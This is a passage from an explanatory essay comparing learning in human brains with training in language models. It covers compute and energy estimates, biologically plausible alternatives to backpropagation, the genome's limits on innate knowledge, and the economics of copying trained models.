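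However, Byrnes bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much the brain computes, not on how little data people need. That total already includes practice in the imagination, because someone who replays a chess game in their head is using the same brain for the same seconds, usually while paying less attention to the world. If the brain needs only 10^14 FLOP per second, it learns from little data without a huge amount of computation. In that case, the experience with world models and synthetic text reflects the methods researchers have found so far, not what is possible.

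Byrnes's critics can still argue that the brain computes more than he thinks, or that evolution supplied structure that a new AI would need a lot of computation to learn. Memory is another weak point. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, thinks that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because compressing the brain's information into less memory would require more computation. Byrnes estimates in reply that GPT-3 already gets about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the part of the brain that handles language. He assumes that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it, but the usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10^12, which cuts the advantage to roughly threefold.

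His greatest worry is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more computing power. Comparison with the brain can make his claim plausible, but only a working algorithm could confirm it.

### Twenty watts

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Developers seldom publish the energy used to train their models, but Meta has published enough detail to estimate it for Llama 3.1 405B, its large open model from 2024. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each rated at up to 700 watts. If the chips drew full power throughout, they used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling and the rest of the data centre. That would run about 6,200 human brains from birth to the age of 20.

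Much of that gap may come from the chips and not from the way the model learns. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is nearly 60 times a brain's total over 20 years. The remaining factor of about 100 is the difference in energy per operation. But this division depends entirely on the assumed rate:

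| Assumed rate of the brain, in FLOP per second | Extra computation by the model | Extra energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5,800-fold | About equal |
| 10^15 | 58-fold | About 100-fold |
| 10^17 | None; the model used about 40% less | About 10,000-fold |

In the first row, better learning methods could in principle close almost the whole gap. In the last row, the model has already used less computation than the brain, so only more efficient hardware could close the gap. We therefore can't use the energy comparison to work out how much room there is for better methods until we know how much the brain computes.

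The size of the gap also depends on the model. Karpathy's small *nanochat* model, which beats GPT-2, trained for about three hours on eight H100 chips. At full power, the chips would use about 17 kilowatt-hours in that time, as much as a brain uses in five weeks. This doesn't show that the training was more efficient than a childhood, because the model learned much less than a child does.

A company can also copy a trained model, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning. If a company runs more than 6,200 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses while a person grows up. If those copies give 10 billion answers in total, the training energy comes to about 2.2 watt-hours per answer, which is what a brain uses in about six and a half minutes.

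Producing the answers takes energy too. At about two operations per parameter for each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If an H100 runs at a fifth of its maximum speed, this uses about 0.8 watt-hours. That brings the total to 3 watt-hours, less than the 10 that a person's brain uses in half an hour of writing. But if the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, it uses about 16 watt-hours more, and the total is then higher than the brain's.

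## How learning in brains differs from improvement in language models

People keep learning as they work, but in most products a language model's parameters stay fixed after release. The model improves mainly when its developers train a new version, which takes data collection, engineering and a lot of money. How fast people learn is therefore only indirect evidence of how fast language models will improve.

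### How backpropagation works

To train a network, the optimizer has to know whether raising each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation is the procedure that works this out. Take a network with only two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies the input x by w₁ to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output. Let e be the output minus the correct answer, and let the loss be half of e squared. Then

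effect of w₂ on the loss = e · h

effect of w₁ on the loss = e · w₂ · x

Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3. The hidden value is 2 and the output is 6. If the correct answer is 5, then e is 1, and the effects are 2 for w₂ and 3 for w₁. The optimizer moves each parameter in the opposite direction by a small fraction of its effect. If that fraction is a hundredth, w₂ becomes 2.98 and w₁ becomes 1.97. The output is now 5.87, closer to 5. In a large network, the program starts with the error at the output and works back one layer at a time. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output, even with billions of parameters.

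The best-known reason to doubt that brains use backpropagation is that the formula for w₁ contains w₂. A computer can look up w₂ in memory. In a brain, the change to one synapse would have to depend on the strength of another synapse further along, but synapses generally carry signals in only one direction. Separate return connections could carry the error back, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections exactly. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) notes that biological evidence doesn't support such exact symmetry, and that brains probably don't separate training from use as backpropagation does.

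*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning rules by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), lists further difficulties. The network must store the activity of every layer until the error comes back, and the backward pass can't start until the forward pass has finished. For a task that unfolds over time, the program must also work back through a record of all the earlier steps.

### Learning rules that might suit neurons

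*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can learn without exact symmetry, by sending the error back through random connections. In the small example above, this means replacing w₂ in the second formula with a fixed random number. The first corrections may be useless or even harmful, but learning also changes the forward connections, which gradually align with the random feedback well enough for the corrections to help.

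Feedback might also work by changing what neurons do. In a method called equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a stable state on its own, then settles again while something pushes its output slightly towards the correct answer. If a and b are the activities of two connected neurons in the first state, and a′ and b′ their activities in the second, the connection between them changes in proportion to

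a′b′ − ab

Each connection needs information only from the two neurons it joins. Predictive coding instead has one layer predict the activity of a neighbouring layer. Separate neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity, and connections change to reduce it.

The table shows some of the results Al Mubasher and Awad collected. ImageNet is the set of photographs used to test AlexNet, and CIFAR-10 is a much easier set of tiny pictures.

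| Learning rule | Source of the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Random return connections | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet |
| Weight Mirror | Return connections that learn to match the forward ones | 76.6% on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation |
| Equilibrium propagation | The difference between two settled states | 88.3% on CIFAR-10, within about 0.6 points of backpropagation |
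| Predictive coding | Prediction errors between layers | Matches backpropagation on small image sets, but one version needs about 100 times the compute |
| Forward-Forward | A separate goal for each layer | 26.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for backpropagation |

Weight Mirror does well because it restores most of the symmetry that feedback alignment gave up. A strictly local rule sends no error signal back through the network. Al Mubasher and Awad found none that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test or in a language model like GPT. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes training networks of more than ten layers on large datasets as the main challenge for such rules, and the largest language models have many more layers.

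The brain may still do something close to backpropagation. Researchers have found neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds that respond when what happens differs from what was expected. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated a brain circuit with separate cells for errors and for representing the world, and based its long-range connections on the visual cortex of macaques. The circuit learned continuously, without separate forward and backward phases, and its behaviour approximated backpropagation. They report that it learned about as well as ordinary artificial networks on their tests, even when the simulation included many brain areas.

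Known types of brain cell could carry out something like backpropagation, but only experiments on real brains can show whether they do. If they do, the learning rule is probably not the main reason a child needs so much less text than a language model. The advantage would more likely come from the brain's structure, its goals or the experience it gets.

### Why a rule for neurons may be no better on chips

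Neurons have to learn from local and noisy signals that arrive at different times. Graphics processors can multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, which is most of what backpropagation requires, and they have enough memory to store each layer's activity until the error is passed back. A learning rule that does without this speed and memory works around limits that graphics processors don't have, and often has to run the network many more times to do so.

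*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* concludes that the biologically plausible learning rules proposed so far have at best performed about as well as backpropagation. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, as suggesting that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". His suggestion is easier to believe if we judge an algorithm by how much knowledge it fits into each connection rather than by how little text it needs.

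Tests on graphics processors may also put the other rules at a disadvantage, because an idea's success depends partly on the hardware available to test it, and graphics processors suit backpropagation very well. Neuromorphic chips, which keep memory beside the processing units and compute mainly when signals arrive, suit local rules better. One of them, Loihi, solved a particular mathematical problem up to 100,000 times faster than an ordinary processor, using up to a million times less energy. But engineers still train large networks of spiking neurons on graphics processors with a form of backpropagation, then move them to neuromorphic chips.

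### How much evolution can store

Evolution can shape much of an animal's behaviour before it is born. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them.

But whatever evolution passes on in this way has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to 1 gigabyte. (Patel's 3 gigabytes would allow a whole byte for each base pair, four times as much as it needs.)

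Zador compares this with a complete wiring diagram of the brain. With 10^11 neurons to choose from, specifying where one connection goes takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. He assumes 10^14 connections, so the diagram needs

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador's estimate of six orders of magnitude or more is slightly too high, but the conclusion is the same.

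The parameters of a large language model wouldn't fit in the genome either. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 470 times as much as the genome can hold. The genome could hold at most 375 million such parameters, and that would leave no room for instructions to build the rest of the body.

A short instruction can produce an enormous network. "Connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. A tiny roundworm's genome could list each of the animal's roughly 7,000 connections, which would take only about 7 kilobytes, but a mammal's genome has to rely on rules. The genome's size therefore limits how much arbitrary detail evolution can put in a newborn's brain, but not how large or intricate that brain can be. The vocabulary of French is arbitrary in this sense, because no short rule could generate it.

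Some fish have much larger genomes than people do, so Zador suspects that a small genome is useful because it favours general rules over detailed ones. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops this idea with two nested processes. Learning adjusts the brain during an animal's life, while evolution adjusts the genome that specifies the starting circuit. Because the genome is small, evolution tends to find simple wiring patterns that the brain can reuse.

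### What evolution may have supplied instead

Architecture, learning rules and goals all take up little space, so evolution could have supplied them even though it couldn't supply trained parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that he thinks evolution found both good settings and good goals. He adds that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in an interview with him that the goals, or loss functions, were the more important discovery.

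A loss or reward function defines what counts as success. The next-token loss takes only a line or two of code, but it shapes everything a model learns in pre-training. A few innate goals could have a similarly large effect on what a child learns. For example, monkeys raised without seeing a face still prefer faces when they first see them. A preference like this makes a young animal pay attention to what it most needs to learn about, and the animal then learns from experience which face belongs to whom.

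Artificial agents can benefit from similar goals. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 of a standard set of Atari games, though it needed far more practice than a person.

Marblestone's hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of a child's advantage comes from innate rewards. The hypothesis also leaves open how hard those rewards would be to copy. Researchers could write a simple version of curiosity in a few lines of code, but other drives may depend on many small details that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

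### Three ways to compare the two kinds of learning

People who compare brains with language models often disagree because they match up the stages of learning differently.

| Comparison | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training as evolution | Both use enormous amounts of data and finish before an individual life, or a conversation, begins | Evolution passes on less than a gigabyte, while pre-training passes on every parameter, including memorised facts |
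| Pre-training as childhood | Both change connections directly and store language and facts | A child starts with evolved structure, chooses what to explore and sees the results, while a model starts with random parameters and reads text that other people selected |
| In-context learning as lifetime learning | Both can be quick, and both build on earlier learning | A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, while experience can change a brain for life |

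How efficiently a model seems to learn depends largely on the comparison we choose. If we compare pre-training to childhood, Qwen3 needed about 270,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old. If we compare it to evolution, we should also count the experience of the child's ancestors, and the ratio no longer shows that the model learns inefficiently. If we compare a conversation to a lifetime, a model that understands a new notation after one example looks about as quick as a person.

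Zador thinks that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and individual learning, and suggests calling it "supervised evolution". This description fits better than any single row of the table, although developers also do some of evolution's work themselves. They try many architectures and settings and carry the ones that work into the next generation of models. The training code is tiny compared with the finished model, much as the genome is tiny compared with the brain's wiring.

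However, developers can pass on a model's acquired skills as well as its code. Through distillation, a new model can learn from an old one's answers. Human parents can't pass on their French in their genes, so they have to teach it to each child.

### Why one person's learning speed doesn't set the pace

A new generation of language models draws on web text, examples written by paid experts, answers from older models, and millions of attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. All of this shapes one set of parameters. Once the developer has trained and tested the model, every copy has the same skills.

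Copying changes how much inefficiency a developer can afford. Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would grow old before finishing it and could then work on only one project at a time. A developer can pay for it because the model may use the skill in billions of sessions. If teaching a skill costs F, people use it n times, and running the model costs v each time, then

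cost per use = F/n + v

Suppose that training costs $10 million and people use the skill a billion times. The training then adds one cent to each use, and a method that needed a hundredth of the data would save less than a cent. If only one company needs the skill, and only a thousand times, the training adds $10,000 to each use, and the better method would cut this to $100. (The figures are invented, and assume that training costs fall in line with data.)

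Copies of a model can also practise at the same time. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn something, or about six months of full-time work, and a model needs 100,000 hours. If 10,000 copies practise at once, they finish in 10 hours. It would take longer in practice because the copies have to wait for updates to their shared parameters, but the model could still finish months before the person. This works best when developers can run many cheap attempts at once, as they can with programming exercises, and much less well when each attempt takes months or uses up a scarce resource.

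### The case for learning from experience

Sutton, whose essay is the classic argument for scale, doesn't think language models are the best way to use more computing power. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people would say rather than predict what will happen in the world. He wants systems that have goals and keep learning from the results of their own actions, as a squirrel does, and he expects them to overtake systems that depend on human text.

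Reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly meets this objection, because the model learns from the consequences of what it wrote, such as a program failing its tests. But this training normally ends before the model is released. Learning on the job matters most when a task is rare, private or new, because the cost of training a model for it in advance would be spread over few uses.

Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, are like this because they involve unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will complement their work. He says AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

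Later in 2025, Karpathy answered Sutton by contrasting animals with "ghosts". A zebra can run soon after birth, so animals are poor examples of learning everything from experience. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models on human documents as a crude substitute. In Karpathy's view, the resulting models are something like ghosts, imitations of the people who wrote the documents. He thought developers might gradually make these models more like animals, or that the two might remain as different as planes and birds.

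A model that kept learning after release would be closer to what Sutton wants. The main technical obstacle is forgetting. When developers train a network on new material, the optimizer may change parameters that older skills depend on. A DeepMind method from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, reduces this by making important parameters harder to change:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

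Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how important the parameter was for that task. λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. The method helped one network learn several Atari games in turn, though the network still did worse than separate networks trained on one game each.

A product can also save notes and put them in later prompts. This doesn't change the parameters, but the model has to read the notes again each time. Keeping the parameters fixed also makes testing easier. If a million copies each learned from their own users, the developer would have a million slightly different models to test. But if one copy could learn something reliably and the developer could add it to all the others, continual learning would be far more useful in a language model than in one person.

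### When the brain has been a good guide

Brain research has given AI some of its most important ideas. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. The structure of the visual cortex helped inspire networks that search for the same pattern in every part of an image, and studies of animal learning influenced reinforcement learning.

Replay, in which a system trains again on stored experiences, is a less clear case. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recorded brain cells in sleeping rats repeating patterns of activity that had first appeared while the animals explored. DeepMind's researchers cited biology when they used replay in their 2015 Atari agent. But an AI researcher had proposed reusing stored experiences in 1992, before the best-known sleep recordings, so neuroscience may have encouraged the method without being its source.

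The brain has had less influence on recent language models. Al Mubasher and Awad find that neither the Transformer's design nor its training method follows from any biological constraint. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that detailed maps of animals' brain wiring have had no effect on the leading models.

Zador expected the brain to remain a necessary guide. He wrote that a plane is faster than a bird but can't dive into the water and catch a fish. He argued that human intelligence is similarly specialised, so only a machine built like a brain could match it. In 2019, he thought developers should first aim for the intelligence of a mouse. Human intelligence might then be only a small step away, he thought, as it was in evolution. Language models instead became good at writing and programming while robots still struggled with ordinary physical work.

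According to Patel, developers have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but robots still can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm is good enough for useful work, and at least one kind of controller can learn to use it quickly. Developers might build an artificial controller by finding a better learning rule, choosing better goals, or collecting so much data that a slow learner is good enough, but we can't infer from the human example how to build one, which approach will work first, or how long it will take.
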